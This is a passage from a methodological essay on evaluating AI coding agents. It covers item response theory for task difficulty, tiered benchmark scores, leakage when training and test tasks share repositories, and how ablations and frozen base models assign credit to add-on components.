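Raw failure rates can mislead when different agents attempt different tasks. If only strong agents try task A and only weak ones try task B, B may look harder even when it is easier. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of each agent and the difficulty of each task together. In its simplest form, the probability that agent *a* solves task *t* is

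P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_a − β_t)),

where θ_a is the agent's ability and β_t is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance. An agent with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. A computer finds the values that best fit a table of successes and failures, which can have gaps where an agent never attempted a task.

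The formula measures ability on a single scale, so an agent that is better on one task should be better on all of them. It cannot represent a model that is good at database code but poor at graphics. The difficulty value also reflects anything else that affects success, such as overly strict tests or a solution that the models saw during training.

Difficulty on this scale is related to human working time. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits a version of the theory to data collected by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder would take a person about 11.5 times as long. The relationship explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of time, but METR's tasks range from very short to many hours, and the relationship could be much looser within a benchmark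 whose tasks are all of similar length.

Ordinary item response theory can't rate a task that nobody has attempted, so Ge and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate the task's difficulty, β_t, from the issue, the reference solution, the tests and the repository. Its features included a language model's grades of the task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. To predict whether an agent would succeed, they combined the estimated difficulty with the agent's known ability.

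| Benchmark | Same difficulty for every task | Difficulty predicted from features | Difficulty fitted to the actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New tasks from a familiar benchmark* | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
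| *Benchmark absent from training* | | | |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The numbers are AUC values, now for pairs of attempts instead of pairs of tasks. The first column is based only on how good each agent is, with no information about individual tasks. The last column is a ceiling because it uses the results that the predictor is supposed to predict. On SWE-bench Verified, the features closed a little over half of the gap between these columns. On a benchmark absent from training, they closed less than a third, or slightly more than a third with the graded criteria alone.

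An AUC of the kind in the first column needs care because it compares attempts by different agents, as Krsteski and Meyer (2026) point out in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*. If a strong agent succeeds on one task and a weak agent fails on another, a predictor can rank the two attempts correctly based only on which agent is stronger. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806, although this can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Al-Haque and Johnson studied a single agent, so their figures don't have this problem, and a constant prediction would score 0.5.

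Krsteski and Meyer therefore prefer to measure how well a predictor ranks the tasks within each benchmark. They used 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks for coding, mathematics, web browsing and other work, with results from 497 agent configurations. Their features didn't require a reference solution. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task, then measured how uncertain several small language models were about each next word of that reasoning. A predictor using these uncertainty measures and other features, such as the task's length and structure, had a rank correlation with fitted difficulty of 0.40 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.23 when the benchmark was new. The length of the task description alone gave about 0.1 in both cases.

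DARE's correlations of 0.48 to 0.62 are higher, but Lee and colleagues had an easier problem because all their tasks were Python issues and their predictor could use the reference patch and the tests. Krsteski and Meyer's results are probably a better guide to what to expect for a new type of task before anyone has solved it.

A difficulty predictor's errors can also be useful. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, two SWE-bench Verified tasks from the Django project had the same predicted difficulty, close to average. Agents solved one only 9% of the time, and an OpenAI audit had found that its description left out necessary information. Agents solved the other 72% of the time, and the same audit had discussed it as a case of contamination. Two known examples don't show how often this check would work, but a large gap between predicted and observed difficulty is a reasonable cue to inspect a task.

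### The same score from different tiers

Tier scores can show differences between systems that an overall score hides. Suppose two systems, A and B, are tested on RepoKG-50, and a company's workload has a much larger share of advanced tasks than the benchmark does.

| | Share of RepoKG-50 | Share of company's work | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 35% | 10% | 70% | 55% |
| Intermediate | 45% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
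| Advanced | 20% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| **Overall score on RepoKG-50** | | | **49.75%** | **49.75%** |
| **Expected score on company's work** | | | **37.5%** | **45.5%** |

Each overall score is the average of the tier scores, weighted by each tier's share of the tasks. For system A on RepoKG-50, that is 0.35 × 70 + 0.45 × 45 + 0.20 × 25 = 49.75. The systems tie on the benchmark, but B would solve eight more of every 100 tasks at the company. If the company's work were 60% beginner, 30% intermediate and 10% advanced, A would lead 58% to 52%.

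Either set of tier scores would fit SemanticForge's reported score of 49.8%. The benchmark's builders chose its 35/45/20 mix, and nothing in the paper suggests that it matches the mix in ordinary development. Two benchmarks with different mixes can give the same system very different overall scores, even if its score within each tier is the same on both.

This kind of reweighting assumes that an advanced task at the company is about as hard as an advanced task in the benchmark. That is a strong assumption for RepoKG-50, whose tiers also differ in where their tasks came from. The company would do better to rate a sample of its own past tasks by the same rules and run the system on them.

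### What a tier label permits one to say

If a benchmark defines its tiers clearly and reports a score for each, a reader can say, for example, that a system solved 40% of the tasks whose reference solution changes several files. That statement is true whether or not those tasks are harder than the others.

Calling the tier "hard" requires evidence that agents fail on it more often, and that evidence should come from agents other than the one under test. Suppose a team runs its agent once, labels every failed task hard, and runs it again. The agent will pass some of the "hard" tasks by luck the second time, so it will seem to have improved on them without any change. This is a practical risk, since Qwen3-Coder had mixed results on 17.7% of Al-Haque and Johnson's tasks. Labels based on the edit or the required context avoid this circularity, but RealBench's level 2 shows that they can put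 the tiers in the wrong order.

A lower score in the advanced tier doesn't establish why the system failed. Advanced tasks may combine larger edits, more required context, vaguer instructions and stricter tests. To show that the amount of required context causes the failures, a researcher would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the task fixed, or at least compare tasks with edits of similar size.

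We can't make even the simplest of these statements about RepoKG-50. Its labels describe what the test set contains, but without scores by tier we can't tell where SemanticForge's 15.6-point gain over the base model came from. It could have come largely from single-file changes.

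## What does a score mean when training and test tasks share repositories?

SemanticForge scored 49.8% on 50 projects that its query planner had already trained on, so the score is only indirect evidence of how it would perform on a new project. The strength of that evidence depends on how much a system gains from having trained on a project, which a few experiments have measured.

### How a stratified split works

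RepoKG-50 averages 85 tasks per repository. Suppose the parcel package has 85 tasks, in the benchmark's usual mix of difficulty tiers. A stratified split shuffles the tasks within each tier, then assigns 60% of them to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, with some rounding.

| Tier | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 18 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 7 | 8 | 38 |
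| Advanced | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| **All** | **51** | **17** | **17** | **85** |

Repeating this for the other 49 repositories and pooling the results gives the full training, validation and test sets.

Stratification keeps the mix of repositories the same in the training and test sets. If the team had shuffled all 4,250 tasks together, the parcel package would still supply 17 test tasks on average, but the number would typically fall between 10 and 24. The sets would still share repositories, because the chance that a project with 85 tasks contributes none to the test set is about six in a billion. If a paper mentions only a "random split" of tasks, its test set almost certainly shares repositories with its training set too.

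Zhang and colleagues also list five-fold cross-validation by repository and a comparison of snapshots from different dates among their validation methods, but their main score comes from the stratified test set.

### When a known project is the right test

Some users only need to know how well a system works on projects it has trained on. A company that tunes a coding tool on its own code and then uses it on the same code has little reason to care how the tool performs elsewhere. *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, presents a cheap way to train agents for this purpose and examines how results on the web framework Django change with the share of Django data in the training mix. Measuring this kind of specialization requires test tasks from Django itself.

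Even so, the company will use its tool on future tasks, so it should train on older tasks and test on newer ones. *Learning to Commit* (2026) follows this design in one internal repository. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 writes a document of lessons from 24 past commits. It then attempts seven later tasks, as does a second agent with the same model and tools but no document. With only seven tasks, each one would move a solve rate by 14 percentage points, so the study is more useful as an example of the design than as a measurement.

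When training and test tasks share repositories, a score can't show whether a system learned a general skill or facts about those repositories. SemanticForge's planner might learn to fetch `units.py` whenever an instruction mentions weight, or it might learn to look up the unit of any quantity before comparing it with a number. Both habits would help with the parcel package's 17 test tasks, but only the second would help in a project that measures temperatures.

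### How knowledge crosses the split

Training and test tasks overlap most obviously through shared code, such as the parcel package's error type and unit conversion. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a way to limit this overlap within one repository. The method puts each class in the same set as the classes it inherits from and those that inherit from it, and leaves out the project's tests. But a stand-alone helper such as a gram converter isn't tied to other classes by inheritance, so calls to it can still appear in both the training and test sets.

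Near-duplicate tasks can also carry answers from training to test. A system that has trained on "raise a ShippingError above 30 kg" has most of the answer to "raise a ShippingError above 150 cm". RepoKG-50 has about 43 generated tasks per repository, and their description names only four broad types, so some of them probably resemble each other closely. Zhang and colleagues mention no check for duplicates when they describe the dataset. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for completing hardware-design code, uses a program that fills in the gap in each example, computes a digital fingerprint of the resulting text, and discards any test example whose fingerprint matches one in the training data. The check ignores some differences in formatting, but it misses duplicates that differ by even one variable name.

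Later commits can also reveal earlier fixes. Suppose the parcel maintainers add the 30 kg limit in March, and in June move it into a constant, `MAX_WEIGHT_GRAMS`, set to 30,000. If the June change is a training task and the March change is a test task, the system has trained on later code that already contains the limit it is tested on adding. RepoKG-50 takes an average of 25 tasks per repository from commit histories, of which about 15 would go to training. Under a random split, the chance that at least one of those 15 is later than a given test task is 15 in 16, or 94%. Most later commits will concern something else, but a random split does not exclude those that reveal the fix.

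SemanticForge is less exposed to these leaks than many systems because its planner only selects context, so it can memorise where the useful code is but not the patch itself. A system that trains the code-writing model can memorise both the location and the patch.

### Splits by repository and by time

The choice of split became a subject of study before repository-level benchmarks were common. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, looked at models that write comments for Java code or suggest names for its methods. Of 18 earlier papers on such models, 15 had mixed examples from all projects before splitting them, four had kept projects separate, and none had split by date. (One paper used two methods.) Nie and colleagues matched each type of split to a situation in which a developer might use the model:

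- **Mixed-project:** the developer has commented part of a project and wants the model to comment the rest.
- **Cross-project:** the project has no comments yet, so the model can learn only from other projects.
- **Time-segmented:** the developer uses a model trained on existing code while writing new code.

They then trained the same models under each type of split, always on 50,879 examples, and compared the results on test examples common to both splits, so any difference in scores comes from the training data. They also removed exact duplicates of training examples from the tests.

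Comments were scored with BLEU, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model scored 58.1 after mixed-project training and 14.1 after cross-project training. In a separate comparison, it scored 65.6 with mixed-project training and 56.3 when it trained only on older code. So most of the advantage of training on code from the same project remained when the data was split by date.

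The split even changed which model was better at naming methods. Code2Vec beat Code2Seq by 57.9 to 46.5 in F1 score after mixed-project training, but lost by 16.7 to 33.0 after cross-project training. F1 combines the share of suggested words that were right with the share of correct words that the model found. Code2Vec can only choose names that occur in its training data, while Code2Seq builds them from smaller pieces. Choosing from known names works well on familiar projects because they reuse their names.

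A drop from 58 to 14 is probably much larger than one would see today, because those models learned nearly everything from the training set. Pretrained models still show a drop, though. *JavaVulBench* (2026) tests models that detect security flaws in Java code. One of them, UniXcoder, had an F1 of 0.446 (on a scale from 0 to 1) under a random split and 0.298 when tested on projects that were not in its training set. GraphCodeBERT fell from 0.343 to 0.256. However, each split had its own test set, so the new projects may simply have been harder.

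### How much does familiarity add?

An untrained model can help separate familiarity from difficulty. If it also does worse on the held-out repositories, their tasks are probably harder, and that part of the gap has nothing to do with training. Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code2LoRA*, provide the figures for such a comparison. Their benchmark, RepoPeftBench, contains 604 Python repositories:

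- 409 that supply both training and test tasks
- 103 held-out repositories, 51 for validation and 52 for testing
- 92 that developers created after the cutoff date of 1 April 2025, used only for testing

In each task, the model completes an assertion, the line in a test that states the expected result. For the parcel package, the prompt might be a test file up to `assert quote(2000, "FR") ==`, and the model would have to supply the price. Answers are scored by exact match. The base model is Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which is very small by current standards.

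RepoPeftBench has two tracks. The static track takes its tasks from one snapshot of each repository. It splits the tasks from the 409 familiar repositories at random, 8:1:1. The commit-based track creates tasks from assertions that developers added or changed over time, and within each familiar repository, its training tasks all come from earlier commits than its test tasks.

Hotsko and colleagues compared several ways of training. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added without changing the original ones. The "single adapter" is one adapter trained on all the repositories. Code2LoRA, their method, trains a second network that reads a repository and produces an adapter for it, even if that repository is new. The Static version reads one snapshot, while the Evo version also follows the commits.

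The effect of familiarity is the gain from training in familiar repositories minus the gain in held-out ones:

(T_familiar − U_familiar) − (T_held-out − U_held-out),

where T is the trained model's score and U the untrained model's. For full fine-tuning on the static track, this is (55.9 − 46.8) − (51.4 − 45.7), or 9.1 − 5.7 = 3.4 points. The last column of the table gives the result for each method.

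| Model | Familiar repositories | Held-out repositories | Gap | Effect of familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Static track* | | | | |
| Untrained | 46.8% | 45.7% | 1.1 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.9% | 51.4% | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Single adapter | 50.4% | 47.4% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Code2LoRA-Static | 66.2% | 63.8% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| *Commit-based track* | | | | |
| Untrained | 29.3% | 31.5% | −2.2 | – |
| Single adapter | 61.3% | 55.1% | 6.2 | 8.4 |
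| Code2LoRA-Static | 60.6% | 55.7% | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Code2LoRA-Evo | 64.5% | 60.3% | 4.2 | 6.4 |

On the commit-based track, the untrained model did worse in the familiar repositories, so the test tasks there were probably harder. If so, the single adapter's raw gap of 6.2 points understates the effect of familiarity.

The subtraction is accurate only if harder tasks lower a trained and an untrained model's scores by the same number of points, which may not be true. One check is to compare against a different untrained system. On the commit-based track, the untrained model with retrieved code added to its prompt scored 37.4% in familiar repositories and 36.8% in held-out ones. Subtracting that 0.6-point gap instead reduces the single adapter's effect from 8.4 points to 5.6. The same check on the static track raises the effect of full fine-tuning from 3.4 points to 4.1. Both effects remain positive,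 but their size depends on the comparison system and on which 52 repositories were held out.

Most of the gain from training carried over to held-out repositories. On the commit-based track, the single adapter gained 32.0 points in familiar repositories and 23.6 in held-out ones. A paper that reported only the first figure would overstate the gain on new projects by about a third. For full fine-tuning on the static track, the gains were 9.1 and 5.7 points, so the overstatement would be about 60%.

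### What the models carried over

Models' familiarity with a repository is partly visible in their answers. On the static track, about 90% of correct answers in familiar repositories had already occurred as answers in the training data, compared with 58% to 64% in held-out repositories. The untrained model was at the top of the held-out range, so much of the overlap there comes from common values such as `True`, `0` and `None`.

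Test assertions in familiar repositories were also more likely to have a form seen in training. Hotsko and colleagues replaced names, numbers and strings with placeholders to get a template for each assertion. Only 5.5% of the test tasks in familiar repositories had a template that never occurred in training, compared with 20.3% in held-out repositories. On those 5.5%, Code2LoRA-Static scored about the same as full fine-tuning (38.5% and 38.1%), although it led by about ten points overall. A test set drawn from shared repositories therefore contains few of the tasks on which this lead disappears.

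In held-out repositories, more than four-fifths of the gain from full fine-tuning came from tasks whose answers never occurred in the training set, so the model could not have copied them. These made up about half of the test tasks, and the score on them rose from 32.8% to 42.2%. On the other tasks, it rose from 58.9% to 60.9%.

It is less clear why familiarity had a larger effect on the commit-based track, where the single adapter's figure was 8.4 points, compared with 1.9 on the other track. One possible reason is that many test tasks may be near-duplicates of training tasks, because when a developer edits an assertion, the old version can be a training task and the new one a test task. Another is that the two tracks differ in how much of each test file the model sees. Later commits can't have revealed earlier answers within a familiar repository, because the split follows the order of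 the commits.

Training on a project doesn't always help, even when the test tasks come from that same project. Hotsko and colleagues also trained a separate adapter for each familiar repository. On the commit-based track, these adapters scored 64.2% overall, but in 41 of 389 repositories they scored lower than the untrained model. This was most likely in repositories with few training tasks. A company with one small codebase could have the same problem.

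In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), agents trained on 500 examples of locating functions in a codebase and then attempted SWE-bench issues. Taking the examples from SWE-bench's own 12 repositories didn't improve the results, while taking one example from each of 500 repositories worked better than taking them all from seven large ones. This doesn't contradict RepoPeftBench. Less project knowledge may carry over from finding functions to fixing bugs, and the 12 repositories supplied only about 42 examples each. SWE-bench's projects are also well known, so the model may have learned about them in pretraining.

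The type of split affects comparisons between methods as well as their scores. Code2LoRA-Evo led the single adapter by 3.2 points in shared repositories and 5.2 in held-out ones, so a benchmark with only shared repositories would have understated its advantage on new projects. Part of the lead may come from extra data, since Code2LoRA-Evo trained on 215,129 tasks and the single adapter on 44,149. The single adapter and Code2LoRA-Static ranked in opposite orders on the two splits, as Code2Vec and Code2Seq had done, but the gap was less than a point on each.

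### Why scores rose on the newest repositories

Every method scored higher on repositories from after the cutoff, even though one would expect these to be the hardest, since neither the training data nor the base model's pretraining could include them.

| Model | Held-out repositories from before the cutoff | Repositories created after the cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.5% | 44.6% | +13.1 |
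| Single adapter | 55.1% | 72.3% | +17.2 |
| Code2LoRA-Evo | 60.3% | 74.1% | +13.8 |

Scores rose on the newest repositories mainly because the answers were shorter. The median answer there had 7 characters, compared with 12 or 13 in the older repositories, and short answers are easier to match exactly. On the static track, Code2LoRA-Static was right on 78.1% of answers with three to five characters and 24.7% of those with 20 or more. The untrained model's score also rose, by 13.1 points, which confirms that the newest tasks were easier for this kind of model regardless of training.

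Code2LoRA-Evo's lead over the single adapter shrank from 5.2 points in the older repositories to 1.8 in the newest ones. Easier tasks leave less room for a lead, but that explains only part of the change, because the percentage by which Code2LoRA-Evo reduced the single adapter's errors also fell, from 12% to 6%.

Hotsko and colleagues suggest that part of the method's advantage comes from editing patterns it learned from the training repositories. If so, its lead should be smallest in the new repositories that least resemble the training ones, but it was largest there, at 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 points in the most similar third. Short histories may better explain why the lead was smaller in new repositories than in older ones. Code2LoRA-Evo learns about a project from its commits, and the new repositories had an average of 21 commits with test tasks, compared with 130 in the older ones.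 In the older repositories, its lead grew from about 3.5 points early in a project's history to about 6 points late in it. Even the early lead is larger than the 1.8 points in the new repositories, however, so something else must contribute.

Hotsko and colleagues also required 300 GitHub stars for the older repositories but not for the newest ones. A split by creation date can therefore change the age, popularity and typical answers of the test projects at the same time, so the rise from 60.3% to 74.1% is not evidence that Code2LoRA-Evo works better on new projects. The comparison between methods on the newest repositories is still fair, since all the methods were tested on the same tasks.

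### Test sets that mix familiar and new repositories

Some test sets contain both kinds of repository. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on SWE-Proof, which adds formal specifications to the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, the model writes a small Python program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a verifier checks the proof.

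Ma and colleagues put five repositories entirely in the training set and six entirely in the test set. The largest repository, a web framework with 231 tasks, was too big for either set, so they split it into 184 training tasks and 47 test tasks. Those 47 make up 43% of the 109 program-writing tasks in the test set, and the other 62 come from repositories not used in training. The team chose this mix to cover both familiar and new repositories, but reports a single pooled score.

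This makes the gains hard to interpret. In one experiment, the model also had to fix the issue in the real repository. Training raised the number of issues it resolved from 65 of the 109 (59.6%) to 79 (72.5%). The 14 additional fixes could all have been in the web framework, which would mean a 30-point gain there and none in the new projects, or all in the new projects, which would mean a 23-point gain there and none in the web framework. Separate scores for the web framework and the new projects would have ruled out at least one of these extremes.

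For writing programs with proofs, the reported score rises from 56.3% to 100%. A perfect score on all 109 tasks would leave no gap between familiar and new repositories after training, but the reported score may cover only part of the test set, with an unknown share of new repositories. No whole number of tasks out of 109 gives 56.3% or the 87.5% that the paper reports for a variant of the method. Both figures would fit a sample of 16 or 32 tasks.

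Overlap is much less of a problem when researchers publish the results for the affected tasks. *MindForge* (2026) compares the 562 repositories behind its training data with those in several benchmarks and finds five in common, which account for 17 test tasks. The untrained model solved 11 of these tasks and the trained model solved 12, so familiarity with the five repositories can have added very little to the trained model's scores. Readers can also exclude the 17 tasks and recalculate the scores.

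## What does freezing the base model isolate?

Zhang and colleagues credit SemanticForge's entire 15.6-point lead over plain Code-Llama-34B to what they built around the model, because they never changed the model. That reasoning holds only if the two systems differ in no other way, and the comparison covers only one base model.

### How freezing assigns credit

If a team trained Code-Llama-34B on the parcel package's tasks and added a query planner at the same time, either change could explain a better score. With frozen weights, the model contains the same information about the parcel package throughout the experiment. If it used to set the limit at 30 and now sets it at 30,000, the new components must have caused the change, through either the information they gave it or the code they kept it from writing. Hotsko and colleagues used the same logic when they tested Code2LoRA on a single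 frozen model.

For a base model m, the gain from an add-on component is

gain(m) = score(m with the component) − score(m without it).

Freezing the base model keeps m the same in both terms, but other things can still differ. On RepoKG-50, the plain model wrote one version of its answer, while SemanticForge searched over five partial versions. That wider search might raise the score even without a knowledge graph.

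Add-on components also tend to use more computing, which can raise scores by itself. Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, using LEGO, a system that builds repositories from a library of 1,424 reusable pieces of code. They score results on a scale where 0 is an empty package and 1 matches the original code. GPT-5.6-terra scored 0.513 with LEGO at $2.08 per task, and 0.318 without it at $1.55. Giving the plain model extra attempts raised its cost to $2.07 per task but its score only to 0.344, so extra computing explains little of LEGO's gain.

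### What RepoKG-50's ablations attribute

An ablation removes or weakens one component and measures the loss. Zhang and colleagues ran five on SemanticForge.

| Version | Pass@1 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49.8% | – |
| Knowledge graph 30 days out of date | 45.7% | 4.1 |
| Keyword search instead of the trained planner | 43.6% | 6.2 |
| Graph built from code analysis only, without test runs | 42.5% | 7.3 |
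| No constraint checking | 40.9% | 8.9 |
| No constraint checking and no test runs | 35.2% | 14.6 |
| Base model with keyword search | 34.2% | 15.6 |

Replacing the planner, the only trained part of SemanticForge, with keyword search lowers the score by 6.2 points, or about 53 of the 850 test tasks. The version without the planner still beats the base model by 9.4 points. This eases one concern about the shared repositories, because those 9.4 points can't come from anything the planner memorised about the 50 projects.

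The losses from removing each of the four components alone add up to 26.5 points, although the whole system gains only 15.6. This can happen because a task that needs several components counts towards the loss for each one. Suppose a system solves ten more tasks than its base model, of which three need only the planner, three need only the constraint checker and four need both. Removing either component loses seven tasks, so the two losses add up to 14. If either component were enough for some tasks, the sum could instead fall short of the gain, because removing just one would not lose those tasks. It would therefore be wrong to attribute 57% of SemanticForge's gain (8.9 out of 15.6) to the checker, since the same arithmetic would attribute 170% of it to the four components.

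The 4.1-point loss from using an outdated graph also depends on how old a graph the team chose to test. The loss was 12.7 points in repositories with more than 100 commits since the graph was built.

Zhang and colleagues call the combined loss from removing constraint checking and test runs "super-additive", which would mean that it exceeds the sum of the separate losses. It is actually smaller, at 14.6 points against 7.3 + 8.9 = 16.2. The scores do fit their conclusion that the two components help each other, however. Starting from the version with neither (35.2%), constraint checking alone adds 7.3 points and test runs alone add 5.7, while the two together add 14.6, which is 1.6 more than the sum. When components depend on each other, the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, and the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. But 1.6 points is about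 14 tasks, and the paper reports only that the standard error of each score is below 2%, so the interaction could be noise.

The version that scored 35.2% presumably still had the trained planner, the graph from code analysis and the five-version search, yet it beat the base model by only one point. So the wider search probably added little by itself. The planner's 6.2 points also seem to depend on the other components, so it would be a mistake to credit them to the planner alone.

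### What freezing leaves uncontrolled

Some of the models compared with SemanticForge were trained on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on its training tasks or repositories, and all three beat the frozen Code-Llama-34B, which has at least 150 times as many weights. CodeT5+ scored 39.2%, UniXcoder 37.4% and GraphCodeBERT 35.7%, compared with 34.2% for Code-Llama-34B. Training on these repositories may raise scores a lot, or the benchmark may reward something that small models learn easily. The most helpful comparison, with Code-Llama-34B fine-tuned on the same 2,550 tasks, is missing. If that model had also reached about 50%, the knowledge graph would be one of two ways to get the same gain.

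SemanticForge's measured gain also depends on which retrieval method the plain model uses. RAG-Code, a competing system that gave Code-Llama-34B context found by embedding search, scored 40.1%, and SemanticForge scored 9.7 points higher.

A trained component can also become fitted to the model it was trained with. SemanticForge's planner was trained with rewards based on code that Code-Llama-34B wrote, so it may have learned to fetch the context that helps that model. Another model might need different context, or less of it.

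The provider of a hosted model can also change the model behind a name. Zhang and colleagues report 41.7% for GPT-4 without giving a dated version. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives an idea of how much a replacement can matter. It compares three scaffolds on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the OpenCode scaffold solved 19 tasks and the other two solved 21 to 23. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the vendor's replacement, OpenCode solved 27 in both of its runs and the others solved 20 to 24. Liu and Han could treat the two as separate models because the vendor changed the name. If a provider replaced a model halfway through an experiment without changing its name, the resulting change in score could be mistaken for the effect of a component.

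Finally, a frozen model keeps everything it learned in pretraining, including anything it memorised about the test repositories.

### Does the gain survive a stronger base model?

A stronger model may already do what a component adds. This is likely with constraint checking, because better models make fewer of the errors that a checker blocks. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested six models with a checker that blocks type and syntax errors while a model writes TypeScript. On 159 stand-alone problems, at the least random setting, the checker raised the share of Code-Llama-34B's programs that compiled from 92.6% to 94.9%, but the share that passed all tests fell from 50.3% to 46.5%. Without the checker, 98.1% of Qwen-2.5-32B's programs compiled, and adding it lowered the share of correct programs from 82.3% to 72.3%.

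The checker made results worse because it rejected some valid TypeScript, which led the models to write unusual code until they ran out of time or space. In a separate experiment with a syntax checker that accepted every valid program, results improved by up to 54% for a model with 2 billion weights and by 2.5% for one with 32 billion. SemanticForge's checker uses the function signatures in a repository, so it can catch errors that don't arise in stand-alone problems, and its 8.9-point gain may be real. But the gain would probably be smaller with a model that rarely gets a signature wrong.

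Four studies from 2026 ran one component with several base models:

- Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, gave nine open models an embedding search and a code graph. On 500 SWE-bench tasks, a model succeeded if its first ten answers named every function that needed changing.
- Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents*, gave six models a map of each repository's packages and modules. The models had to pick the files that 100 real pull requests went on to change.
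- Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026), in *RECUBE*, gave three models a toolkit that shows which other files call the code they are writing. The models rebuilt files from which the benchmark had removed the function bodies, and a file counted only if it passed all its tests.
- Jin and colleagues ran LEGO with 13 models.

The table gives the gains in points, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | What the score measures | Gain, from weaker to stronger models |
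|---|---|---|
| Bellam | Finding the functions to change | Qwen3-4B 10.1, Qwen3-14B 7.3, Qwen3-32B 2.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | Finding the files to change (F1) | Claude Sonnet 4 8.9, Sonnet 4.5 7.4, Opus 4.6 5.8 |
| | | GPT-5.6-Sol 12.1, GPT-6.1-Sol 5.4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Writing a file that passes all tests | Devstral Small 1.9, Qwen3-Coder 30B 2.7, GPT-5 Mini 7.6 |
| Jin and colleagues | Writing a package that passes its tests | Nemotron-Super-3 12.4, GPT-5.6-terra 19.5 |

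The gain shrank when the score measured finding code and grew when it measured writing working code. Four studies with such different tools aren't enough to establish a general rule, but a follow-up experiment by Bellam gives a reason to expect a similar pattern.

With ordinary text search, Qwen3-1.7B found all the relevant code in 27% of its attempts and Qwen3-32B in 63%. The extra tools raised these figures to 51% and 70%. The larger model gained less because it already found all the relevant code in most attempts. Bellam then placed the right answer among the results of a first search. Compared with a search that returned only irrelevant code, this raised the 1.7B model's score by 6.9 points and the 32B model's by 21.4. A stronger model needs less help finding code but makes better use of the help it gets. Whether a component helps a stronger model more or less will depend on which of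 these effects matters more in the task.

The gain also depends on which search tools the model starts with. When Bellam replaced the dedicated search tools with a plain command line, Qwen3-32B found less code by itself, and its gain from the extra tools rose from 2.6 points to 10.2. Bellam also tested placebo tools, which looked identical but returned random code from the same repository. With these, the gain disappeared for most models, which shows that it came from the information the tools returned and not from having more tools to call. The embedding search supplied most of the gain, and for most model sizes the code graph added nothing measurable. This is a reason to test SemanticForge's graph against a good embedding search on a newer model.

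In the study by Sun and colleagues, the map made GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model, more selective. The share of its chosen files that were right rose from 34% to 52%, but it found only 46% of the files that needed changing, down from 53%. The higher F1 might not lead to more solved tasks, because an agent can ignore an irrelevant file, while missing a necessary one usually ruins the fix. The models without the map also had only the task description and a list of the repository's files. A normal coding agent can search inside the files, so the map would probably help it less.

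The growth in ReCUBE depends heavily on one model. Only three of the eight models tested used the toolkit, and GPT-5, the best of the eight, was not one of them. With the toolkit, GPT-5 Mini gained 7.6 points, about 27 of 366 files, over an agent with only a command line. But the same model also beat that agent without the toolkit, scoring 34.0% when it received the whole context in a single prompt and reasoned step by step. The toolkit's gain over that score is 4.8 points. This is still the largest of the three gains, but the models come from different companies and differ in more than strength.

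LEGO improved all 13 of its base models, which is the broadest evidence that a component can keep its value when the base model changes. GPT-5.6-terra gained more points than the weaker Nemotron-Super-3 but less in relative terms, since its score rose by 61% while Nemotron's more than doubled. GPT-5.6-terra also adapted the library code and diagnosed failures in every run, so the runs with weaker base models also used a stronger one. Part of the gain came from library code taken from the same repositories that the models were rebuilding. With a library drawn from other repositories, GPT-5.6-terra's gain fell from 19.5 points to 13.5.

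Changing the scaffold can help one model and hurt another. With Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the 445 easier tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Some of the model's responses hit a length limit, and OpenCode didn't ask it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of those two scaffolds. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow constraints, had a similar result. Moving from OpenCode to the Cline scaffold lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's score from 58.5% to 30.8% and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's by 10.5 points.

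### Fixed models and current models

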